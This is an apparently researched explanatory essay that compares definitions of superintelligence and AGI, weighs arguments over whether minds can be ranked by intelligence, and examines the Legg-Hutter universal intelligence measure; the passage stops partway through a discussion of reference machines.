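# Is superintelligence a well-defined notion, and are humans a benchmark for AI capability?

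## What "superintelligence" and "human level" mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The term applies whatever the intellect runs on, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the kind that runs on a machine. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ on which person and which tasks. A system is "superhuman" on a particular task if it does better than a stated group of people under stated conditions, so a chess program can be superhuman at chess but useless for everything else.

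All of these terms use people as the measure, and critics object to this for three reasons. First, human ability varies too widely for there to be one "human level" that a machine could be far above. Second, computers already surpass people in storage and search, so on some tasks the supposed future event has already happened. Third, nothing shows that human cognition is an optimum for machines, so the human level seems an arbitrary threshold. Whether these objections defeat the notion depends a good deal on the exact wording of the definition, which has changed several times in sixty years.

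### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

The first relevant definition comes from the statistician Irving John Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The word "all" excludes a machine that is merely a very fast calculator. Good thought machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people had it in imagination, according to a remark in organism.earth's collection *All quotes from Irving John Good*. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines would be enough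 to start this process.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined "superintelligence" at least four times, with small differences that matter. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted wisdom, social skills and creativity in science among those fields. He left open whether it is conscious and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured cortical tissue or something else. He excluded organisations such as companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he held that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

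In *FAQ*, a mailing-list post from the same year, Bostrom (1998) wrote "greatly outperforms" where the paper has "much smarter", which shifts the emphasis from what the intellect is to what it does. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to that year's Edge question, Bostrom (2009) required a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". By "intelligence" he meant a wide range of capacities, including creativity, social intuition and wisdom.

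Bostrom's best-known definition comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As quoted in Erler and Müller's *AI as IA* (2025), it applies when an intellect "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The comparison is now with "humans" instead of the best human brains. Bostrom called this definition noncommittal about qualia, or subjective experience, so a system that met it would be a superintelligence even if it had no inner life. He granted that consciousness might matter greatly for some moral questions, but he was interested in what brings a superintelligence about and what it then causes.

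According to Erler and Müller, superintelligence is usually understood as a greater degree of general human intelligence. They use a separate term from Bostrom, "domain-specific" superintelligence, for programs such as Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi better than people do. The dispute is not about this kind of superhuman performance on particular tasks.

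Bostrom split superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. In his example, one running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon (four hours at that rate equal about four and a half years). A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects with overall performance across many very general domains that "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", as Leo and Pablo put it in *Collective superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

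*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses an online search to show how these differ. Someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by a factor.

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded organisations, but the collective form includes them. It also changes the standard of comparison. One reader, in the discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, found this confusing because the usual definition compares a system with a human, whereas the collective one seems to compare it with present-day collectives, which have been improving for a long time. Bostrom accepted that, by Pleistocene standards, humanity today might come close to counting as superintelligent. The machine-learning researcher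 Neil Lawrence raised a related difficulty in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). He argued that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model each other, so he found it hard to separate collective from individual intelligence. He thought a better definition of intelligence would have helped.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. "Human level" here describes overall performance, so a system can reach it without matching people on every task. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks because current models already are, and they allow that a real system's abilities may be "jagged", far above people on some tasks and below them on others.

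They define ASI as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity, which excludes the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as too narrow. An ASI must also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. Twenty thousand such experts would put in 200,000 years of work. The benchmark is now an organisation, which could not itself count as a superintelligence under the 1998 definition.

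### Four blanks

Put side by side, the definitions look like one sentence with four blanks in it: which people, which tasks, how large a margin, and with what tools and time. (Companies and legislators have wordings of their own, with the same blanks.)

| Definition | People | Tasks | Margin | Tools and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | anyone, "however clever" | all intellectual activities | "far surpass" | unstated |
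| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much smarter" | unstated |
| Bostrom, 2009 | the best human brains | every significant cognitive domain | "vastly outperforms" | unstated |
| Bostrom, 2014, in Erler and Müller | "humans" | virtually all domains of interest | "greatly exceeds" | unstated |
| AGI, in Genewein and colleagues | the median person | most cognitive tasks | none: rough equality | unstated |
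| ASI, in Genewein and colleagues | tens of thousands of coordinated experts | virtually all tasks of human interest | reliably better, and about ten times faster | ten years per problem, technology of 2010 |

The last column is the easiest to overlook and probably the most likely to mislead. With unlimited time, people could do anything a computer program can. *Re: Ultimate Potential of SI versus HI/>HI*, a mailing-list reply to Bostrom's early definition, argues that a superintelligence would presumably be computable, so people could in principle simulate it step by step, given enough time and resources. Genewein and colleagues observe that people who may use any technology would also always reach ASI level, because they could build an ASI and have it solve the problem. Even if people don't build one, the human threshold moves as education and better instruments make them more capable.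 Genewein and colleagues chose the date of 2010 and the limit of ten years to keep the threshold fixed.

They also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This definition avoids most of the blanks because it doesn't need a margin or a particular type of expert. They set it aside partly because the bar might be far higher, since people who can amplify themselves with AI may keep contributing well into the superintelligent range. Another reason was that the definition makes it easy to forget that somebody still has to get useful results out of the system.

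The margin column is nearly as bad, because "far", "much", "vastly" and "greatly" have no units. Speed can be given units, and Bostrom took "much" faster to mean something like multiple orders of magnitude, leaving the remaining vagueness to the reader's judgment. It isn't clear what the units would be for quality.

How a system compares with humans depends on which humans are chosen and what time and help they get. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is given 100 written tasks from law, medicine, engineering and other fields, with an hour for each. Compared with ordinary adults who work alone for the same hour without books or software, it makes fewer than a tenth of the median adult's errors on 97 tasks. Compared with leading specialists in each field under the same conditions, it keeps that tenfold margin on 55. If each specialist instead gets a month, a team of twenty colleagues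 and the usual software, the system keeps the margin on 12 tasks and does worse than the specialists on 40.

Whether the system greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest depends on which humans it is compared with and how they work. If they are ordinary adults working unaided for an hour, and the hundred tasks are a fair sample of the domains, then it does, since 97 out of 100 is virtually all and a tenth of the errors is a great margin. If they are specialists with their normal time and equipment, it clearly does not. Bostrom's 2014 sentence allows both readings.

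The older definitions are stricter. Good's "however clever" and Bostrom's "best human brains" both rule out ordinary adults as the comparison, and beating unaided specialists on 55 of 100 tasks falls far short of "practically every field". The system does not count as ASI by the standard of Genewein and colleagues either, though they concede that a system at expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

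In this example, changing only the people used for comparison reversed the verdict, as the count fell from 97 tasks to 55. Filling in the other blanks differently can also reverse it. Someone whose domains of interest include running a company for a year will not think the hundred written tasks settle the question. Someone who takes "greatly" to mean making a hundredth as many errors may count far fewer than 97 successes, even against ordinary adults.

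### What "well defined" can ask for

So Bostrom's 2014 definition, as written, does not settle the case. How serious a problem that is depends on what one wants from a definition, and people who call a notion well defined or ill defined may want different things.

They may want a sharp boundary that puts every possible system on one side or the other. None of the definitions above supplies one. Genewein and colleagues think they can do without it because they treat intelligence as a continuum and need only a significant gap between AGI and ASI. Their formal model of intelligence is the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average success over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. Doing without a sharp boundary seems fair, since plenty of useful words lack one. "Tall" is still meaningful because everyone agrees that a man of 2.10 metres is tall and a man of 1.50 metres is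 not.

A more modest requirement is that a term have agreed clear cases, and "superintelligence" does, at least on paper. A pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, while a single intellect that could outdo a whole research field on virtually any problem would be one by every definition in the table. But the range of doubtful cases is much larger than it is for "tall". Height is one quantity, and its doubtful cases span a few centimetres. "Superintelligence" has four blanks to fill in, and a system can do very well on one filling and poorly on another. The distance from beating the median adult in an hour to beating twenty thousand experts in a year is also enormous. The imagined system falls within that range, and real systems may well stay there for a long time.

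A stricter requirement is that the result should not depend on arbitrary choices. "Tall" mildly fails this requirement, since the same man can be tall among jockeys and short among basketball players. The usual remedy is to say which group one means, and the same can be done for superintelligence by specifying the people, tasks, margin and conditions. But specifying a comparison doesn't justify it. A critic who thinks human ability varies too widely can point to an equally reasonable comparison that reverses the verdict. Defending the use of vague words doesn't answer this critic, who would object to the choice of comparison even if every boundary were precise. A better answer would be a system that came out ahead on every reasonable comparison, because the choice among them would then no longer matter.

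Finally, one may want a test that somebody could carry out. A tape measure can show whether someone is tall, but nothing comparable exists for ASI. Genewein and colleagues list measuring general intelligence above the human range, with a finite and practical benchmark, as an unsolved problem. The worry is old. *Re: Ultimate Potential* quotes a list member who imagined giving Bostrom's definition to a philosopher in Roman times and asking him to devise a test for people on the list. The philosopher would presumably struggle to know what to ask, and people who want to examine an ASI might be in the same position. Lacking a test is different from lacking a concept, since people had heights before anyone had a ruler. But the ruler worked because heights already came in an order, with each one greater than, less than or equal to any other, and it is far from obvious that minds can be ordered in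 this way.

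## Arguments over whether minds can be ranked by intelligence

Several critics think that minds cannot be ranked by intelligence the way people can be ranked by height, and some conclude that "superintelligence" is meaningless.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known version of this argument in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He holds that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, which differs between individuals and between species. He therefore rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence on which people stand above animals and machines are about to pass people. Kelly challenges his readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel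 can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, though it is less capable in other ways. Calculators and search engines also outperform people at particular tasks. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and that machines described this way are better described as different.

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten accepts that intelligence may well have many dimensions, but argues that it doesn't follow that comparisons are meaningless. Playing centre field in baseball, for example, takes running, throwing, accurate hitting, powerful hitting and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so we can conclude that he is a much worse player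 without deciding whether throwing matters more than hitting. One system is said to dominate another in this way if it is at least as good on every task compared and better on at least one.

Kelly's own essay relies on this idea. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", which makes sense only if doing everything better than people is a meaningful notion. So he has a usable sense of "smarter than humans", even though he expects that nothing will ever meet it.

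His main reason for the forecast is that designers always face trade-offs. Machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, and a mind that tries to do everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. That seems right, but the relevant comparison is with people, and a general system can play chess better than they do without matching a dedicated chess program. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Kelly that human minds are specialised. They also point out that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest human player. An engineer could also connect a hundred specialist programs to a dispatcher that sends each problem to the right one. Whether the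 bundle would count as one entity is debatable, though Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence seems to allow it.

A reader raises a better objection in a comment under Felten's post. We know the component skills of centre fielding and can measure them fairly objectively, but it's unclear whether we understand intelligence as well. Felten's example shows that a comparison can still be meaningful when an ability has many dimensions, but it doesn't identify the dimensions of intelligence.

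The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks Kelly can be answered without assuming that a machine would exceed people in every relevant dimension. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he grants that a machine could do so but calls this a rather strong assumption. He then says that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, in a passage from his book *Human Compatible* that Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) also quotes. If he is right, and if losing on one dimension made a comparison meaningless, it would be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees, yet hardly anyone hesitates to do so.

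### Larger than a human

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), a parody dated 1 April, offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a person, though it concedes in a footnote that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions". One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, because it might refer to height, volume, weight or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", people vary on all of these, and no measure is standard. Every future machine, according to this proof, will therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. Another proof is that people already possess universal largeness, since they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders.

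The parody's premises about measures and human variation are true, but a container ship is larger than any person in height, volume and weight. The premises therefore can't support the conclusion on their own. Replacing "large" with "intelligent" doesn't change that, so the short form of Kelly's argument fails. The parody also limits what follows from a point in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which is that people differ so much in culture, schooling and access to tools that "performs at the level of a human" has no well-defined reference point. "As large as a human" has none either, but a container ship is still larger than any human. The lack of a reference point does matter for a grand piano, which is heavier than almost anyone but not as tall as most adults.

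Size and intelligence differ in ways that the joke leaves out. People agree on how to measure height and weight, but they argue about how to measure creativity or judgment. Geometry also links the measures of size. Doubling every length of a solid block increases its volume and weight eightfold, so making an object bigger eventually puts it ahead on every measure. Nothing guarantees that a machine that keeps improving at algebra will also improve at calming a frightened child. We also know from objects such as ships that things can be larger than people, but nobody has seen a mind that beats people at everything. Garfinkel and colleagues show that the idea of a greater-than-human mind isn't nonsense, but this isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

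### Weights and dominance

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop counting an ability as a mark of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess. It is arguably unprincipled because apes presumably have general intelligence too, and nobody uses them as the standard. A human standard also gives little weight to abilities that people lack, such as holding many things in working memory.

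Their charge of vagueness is the most mathematical. To give a mind one overall score, somebody would have to sort cognitive tasks into types, decide how much each type counts, measure performance and combine the results. One scoring model might produce a score of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would produce a very different score.

An example shows when this matters. Suppose the best people score 70 on each of four tasks, and two AI systems take the same tests.

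| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best people | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System A | 90 | 99 | 40 | 60 | 72.25 | 58.9 |
| System B | 95 | 99 | 85 | 90 | 92.25 | 89.4 |

With equal weights, A beats the best people by 2.25 points, but if tasks 3 and 4 count four times as much as the others, A loses by 11.1 points. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about systems like A.

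System B is different. Its lowest score is 85, and a weighted average can never fall below the lowest score in it, so B averages at least 85 whatever the weights are. The people average 70 whatever the weights are. In general, B's overall lead is

$$w_1(b_1-h_1)+w_2(b_2-h_2)+\dots+w_n(b_n-h_n)$$

where $b$ is B's score on a task, $h$ is the human score and $w$ is the weight. If B is never behind and is ahead at least once, the sum is positive for every choice of positive weights. If B is behind on even one task, a critic can put nearly all the weight there and make it lose. Winning under every weighting is therefore the same thing as dominance, and superintelligence defined by dominance needs no single scale.

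Dominance also holds under any marking scheme that keeps the scores within each task in the same order. If the examiners squared every score on task 1, the averages would change a lot, but B would still be ahead of the people on that task. Dominance is also a harder standard to meet than it looks, since the four scores of 70 may belong to four different people. B would then be ahead of a composite that no individual can match.

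Philosophers of language have studied this pattern in everyday words such as "healthier", which D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. Suppose Suzy's muscles and bones are somewhat worse than Bill's. If her heart and circulation are worse too, she is less healthy than he is, and if they are very much better, she is healthier. At some point between these cases she becomes healthier than he is, but nobody can say where, because there are several acceptable ways to combine the dimensions. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call such comparisons vague, which is a much weaker criticism than calling them meaningless. Hedden and Nebel (2024) treat each dimension as a voter who ranks the candidates, so that the mathematics of voting applies to combining the dimensions. In these terms, B wins unanimously, and whether A wins depends on the voting rules.

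Dominance puts only some pairs of systems in order, and it doesn't measure how far apart they are. It can't show that B is twice as intelligent as a person, or that next year's system will improve faster than this year's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a number on its vertical axis. Claims about the speed of an intelligence explosion therefore need some further measure, such as the time a system takes to finish a particular piece of research.

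It also leaves "greatly" undefined. A system that scored 71 on all four tasks would dominate the best people without greatly exceeding them, so somebody still has to set a margin for each task. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a way to set margins for families of tasks. The top level of its scale requires a system to beat groups of experts in every family and meet further conditions on self-improvement, coordination and embodiment. For each family, the margin is the system's average lead divided by the standard error of that lead, and a typical threshold is 2. This margin can be calculated, but it measures how sure the testers can be of a lead rather than how big the lead is. Suppose the difference between system and experts varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 tasks in the family, the standard error is 1, so a lead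 of 2 points passes. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is 0.1, so a lead of 0.2 points passes.

### Loose definitions

In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski complains that "general intelligence" can mean human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI, the ability to model human behaviour, proficiency with language or the capacity to make correct predictions. Because we can define intelligence only by pointing to ourselves, he says, we don't know whether it is a quantity that anyone could maximise. He suggests that the human level might be a trade-off, and that perhaps anything much smarter would be crippled by despair.

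The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) distinguishes vague terms, which have unclear boundaries, from equivocal ones, which change meaning partway through an argument. For instance, somebody might call a program superintelligent because it designs better software, then infer that it can talk anyone into anything. MIRI knows of no case in which Bostrom makes this mistake, and finds that the debate changes little when people replace "general intelligence" with a description of the abilities they have in mind. According to AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, Holden Karnofsky and Dario Amodei already avoid the term "AGI" and describe the particular capabilities that worry them.

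This seems a good answer to the complaint about words, and it gives Cegłowski's warning a practical use. Anyone who suspects an equivocation can write out the abilities and check that the same ones appear in every step. His worry about quantities matters less once the definition rests on dominance, which doesn't require a quantity. He is also inconsistent about it. Earlier in the talk he grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and suggests that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, which requires the kind of scale he doubts.

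MIRI also gives a reason to expect abilities to rise together. Whatever makes people better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines must have evolved for other purposes, and brains have no separate module for marine engineering. So some abilities must be useful across very different problems. If the same were true of machines, improving one such ability would raise many scores at once, and it would be less of a coincidence if one system dominated another. In present AI systems, the link between abilities seems looser than it is in people.

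### Jagged profiles and "virtually all"

System A is an example of a jagged profile. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), citing Gans, credits the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with the term "jagged intelligence". *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, 2026) describes systems that do well on tasks that are very difficult for individual people but make mistakes on tasks that seem easy. It proposes that systems trained on records of human behaviour miss some of the brain functions behind that behaviour because the records carry little information about them. If so, training on richer data about the brain could make the profile more even.

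Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI's abilities to stay uneven for as long as machines and people have different architectures. They call AI "strange intelligence" and warn against judging it by single results. A bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that a machine has the broad abilities that go with such a score in people. The two think mixtures of superhuman strengths and odd deficits are much more likely than a system that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks. Like Kelly's forecast, this is a claim about which machines will exist, and it makes sense only if readers already understand what a general superintelligence would be.

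Performance can also be jagged within a task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, where a small change in phrasing or formatting can change whether the model succeeds. B, which scored 95 on task 1, might therefore always fail the same small group of questions. Such weaknesses can also disappear quickly. In *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a forum post from 2025, the writer asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and received 401. A commenter later tried the same request on a model and reported complete success. This single anecdote doesn't show that every such weakness will disappear.

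If a fifth task is added on which the best people again score 70 but B scores only 60, B still averages 85.8 with equal weights but no longer dominates. A critic can now make B lose by giving the fifth task enough weight, but B wins whenever that task carries less than 60% of the total, however the rest is divided. At exactly 60%, the two sides draw if all the remaining weight goes to task 3, where B's lead is smallest, since 0.6 × 60 plus 0.4 × 85 is 70. B's win therefore depends much less on the choice of weights than A's narrow win does, and it is useful to report how much weight would be needed to overturn it.

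Whether B greatly exceeds people in "virtually all" domains is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the work is divided. B is ahead in four of five tasks, or 80%, which few people would call virtually all. If each of those four tasks covers 24 specialisms and B is ahead in all of them, the count becomes 96 out of 97. If the fifth task is running a company, and it is split into six jobs such as hiring and negotiating, with B behind in each, the count falls to 4 out of 10. Counting gives every item on the list equal weight, so the weight of each kind of work still depends on an arbitrary choice about how to divide it. Any system would also fail some item on a sufficiently fine list, because a peculiarly worded question would trip it up.

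"Virtually all" therefore has to include a judgment about which failures matter, as well as a percentage. If B's fifth task is remembering where it buried several thousand acorns, losing to squirrels matters little. If the task is noticing its own mistakes during a year-long project, failing would spoil much of its other work. AGI Friday uses the same idea to explain why people count as smarter than chimpanzees despite losing to them in a few specific ways. People can irrigate deserts and eradicate diseases, and chimpanzees' survival depends on people allowing it.

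AGI Friday also proposes to call a system AGI once nobody can find a way in which it is less capable than humans. Kenny Easwaran, who helped to develop that argument, replies that even very skilled systems will probably keep doing some things that look dumb and are bad for them. They might learn to avoid their weak spots, much as people turn on the light before entering a dark room, but a system with a big project would still run into some of them. A workable reading of "virtually all" would allow a weakness that the system can get round with its other abilities or a cheap tool. Testers could check this by giving the system whole projects and seeing whether the weakness stops it.

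### Who draws up the list

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to the idea of superhuman AI partly because "superhuman" means "human, but more so". Nobody calls cheetahs or aeroplanes superhuman, although both travel faster than any runner. Superman is superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts, whereas today's AI, she says, is "dark inside". At a conference in 2023, she asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio replied by asking whether she didn't think her brain was a machine.

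Vallor may well be right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Bostrom's definition, as Erler and Müller quote it, doesn't require a system to feel anything. Garfinkel and colleagues parody the objection as the "hard problem of largeness", in which a machine might be physically large but could never be "living large". The parody correctly separates two senses of a word, but it is less fair to Vallor's moral concern that people who hear such machines called superhuman will come to think less of what they themselves are. That concern is a reason to prefer another word, though it has no bearing on whether a machine can outperform people.

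Vallor's objection to defining AI capability by tasks is harder to answer. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", and Vallor asks whether everything people do is a task. Playing with a child, for example, has no solution to reach. She also objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work" and so leaves out everything without a price. Outperforming people on such a list of tasks would only show that a system is good at paid work.

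Adding the unpaid activities to the list only partly solves the problem. If playing with a child matters because of what the child learns or enjoys, we could in principle compare how well different companions do it. But if it matters because the child is playing with his or her own father, neither a machine nor a more intelligent person could take his place. That value is real, but it isn't cognitive performance, so leaving it off the list doesn't reduce the machine's lead on other tasks.

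Goldfeder and colleagues sort the possible lists of tasks by scope. A definition can cover all tasks, important tasks, tasks people can do, or important tasks people can do. Their proposal covers important tasks, including those people can't do. They also argue that humans aren't general, because people with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. This dispute matters more for AGI, which has "general" in its name, than for superintelligence, because a machine can greatly exceed people on a list of tasks whether or not people are general.

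If the set of all computable tasks seems too broad, Genewein and colleagues would allow a list of tasks "of current and future human interest" instead. Such a list can't be finished, because it includes future interests and nobody knows what people will care about in a century.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would still call such lists anthropocentric, and they are, but a definition that openly compares machines with people on things that matter to people has no hidden bias. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is always relative to the "goals and environments of interest", which is close to Bostrom's "domains of interest". Neither phrase specifies whose interests count. An employer, a nurse, a novelist and a general would write different lists, and a developer who chose the tasks after seeing the results could make almost any jagged system look superior. If all four wrote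 their lists before the tests and the machine did far better than people on every list, their disagreement about what matters wouldn't affect the verdict. If it did better on the employer's list but worse on the nurse's, anyone calling it superintelligent would have to say whose list they meant.

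## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and what they leave open

One way to avoid disputes over which tasks a measure of intelligence should include is to include every possible task and find a principled way to weight them. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, flies and computer programs, so they couldn't use IQ scores, which only compare a person with other people. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula.

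### The Legg-Hutter score

In this setting, an agent is anything that receives observations and responds with actions, and its environment is whatever it interacts with. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, but a capable player would notice if they were biased and change the guess. Almost any game, puzzle or test can take this form.

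The score of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

The set $E$ contains every computable environment, meaning one whose responses, or their probabilities, a program could calculate. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which this total can't exceed 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, but most irregular strings have no description much shorter than the string itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a complexity of 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

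Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't each have an equal share of the total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

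The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. Deep Blue scores very low because it earns little reward outside chess, which is too complex to carry much weight. A program that merely records which actions tend to bring rewards after each observation scores higher, since even this crude learning works in many environments. Planning also raises an agent's score. Legg and Hutter give the example of a playground slide where resting at the bottom brings a small reward, climbing brings none, and sliding down brings sixteen times the resting reward. An agent that looks only one turn ahead has no reason to climb.

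AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for everything, and the planning would also be far too slow. But Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can come as close to its score as one likes. Their version of the score gives very little weight to distant rewards, so one such agent just follows a table of AIXI's actions for enough of the opening steps. The table is finite, so a program containing it exists, though nobody could work out its entries.

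AIXI gives superintelligence a scale with an upper end, which the verbal definitions lack. Humans have no special place on this scale. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a person would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses, but they admit that this is difficult to know without experiments. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI, which is at the upper end, has the best weighted average across environments but is not the best in every environment, so a more specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular benchmark.

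The scale has no mark where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues, who define both AGI and ASI by human performance, say that they don't use the score literally. Doing so would require finding the human score and then choosing a margin above it. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, or AIXI's, although Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating such scores in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter describe a related test, the C-Test, which has produced reasonable results for people. It asks them to continue sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g), and grades each question by a computable substitute for $K$. However, it tests only prediction and includes no environment to act in.

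The weights also poorly match what most people mean by superintelligence. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance in the rest almost completely determines the score. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. A realistic simulation of a hospital would surely need more than that, so perfect performance in it would add less than $10^{-30}$ to an agent's score. The hospital could count for far more if the computer used to measure complexity had a hospital simulator built in, which would be consistent with the formula.

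### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore fix a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and measure complexity by the length of programs for that machine. Changing the reference machine can change which of two environments counts as simpler, which can in turn change which agent counts as more intelligent.

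Suppose there are only two environments, and agents A and B earn the rewards below. On one reference machine, environment 1 has complexity 2 and environment 2 has complexity 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On another machine, the complexities are swapped.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score when K is 2 and 4 | Score when K is 4 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2375 | 0.106 |
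| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

A leads comfortably on the first machine and B leads on the second, although neither agent has changed in any way.

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads an interpreter of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore changes the complexity of everything by at most a constant number of bits. This defence works for measuring how far a billion-bit file can shrink, because a thousand bits either way hardly matter. It also works for prediction. Leike and Hutter note that, for the prediction method AIXI builds on, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant.

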